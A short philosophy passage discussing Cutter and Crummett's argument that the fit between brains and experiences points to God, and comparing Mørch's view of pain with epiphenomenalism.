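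Cutter and Crummett take the fit as evidence for God, or for some other tendency in nature towards what is valuable. They argue that most conceivable links between brains and experiences would have produced a poor fit, so the actual one would be extremely unlikely without such a tendency. Someone who finds the fit puzzling need not accept this explanation, because there is no agreed way to assign probabilities to the conceivable links, and counting them differently could give different results.

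The comparison with Mørch's view is more damaging to epiphenomenalism. Cutter and Crummett grant that it is at least hard to conceive of pain having radically different mental effects, such as making someone seek it for its own sake. But they think one can conceive of it having radically different physical effects, such as putting out a candle on the other side of the world. Mørch's view would therefore explain at least why pain makes the woman try to get rid of it. Epiphenomenalists cannot use this explanation, because they deny that the hurting makes her try.
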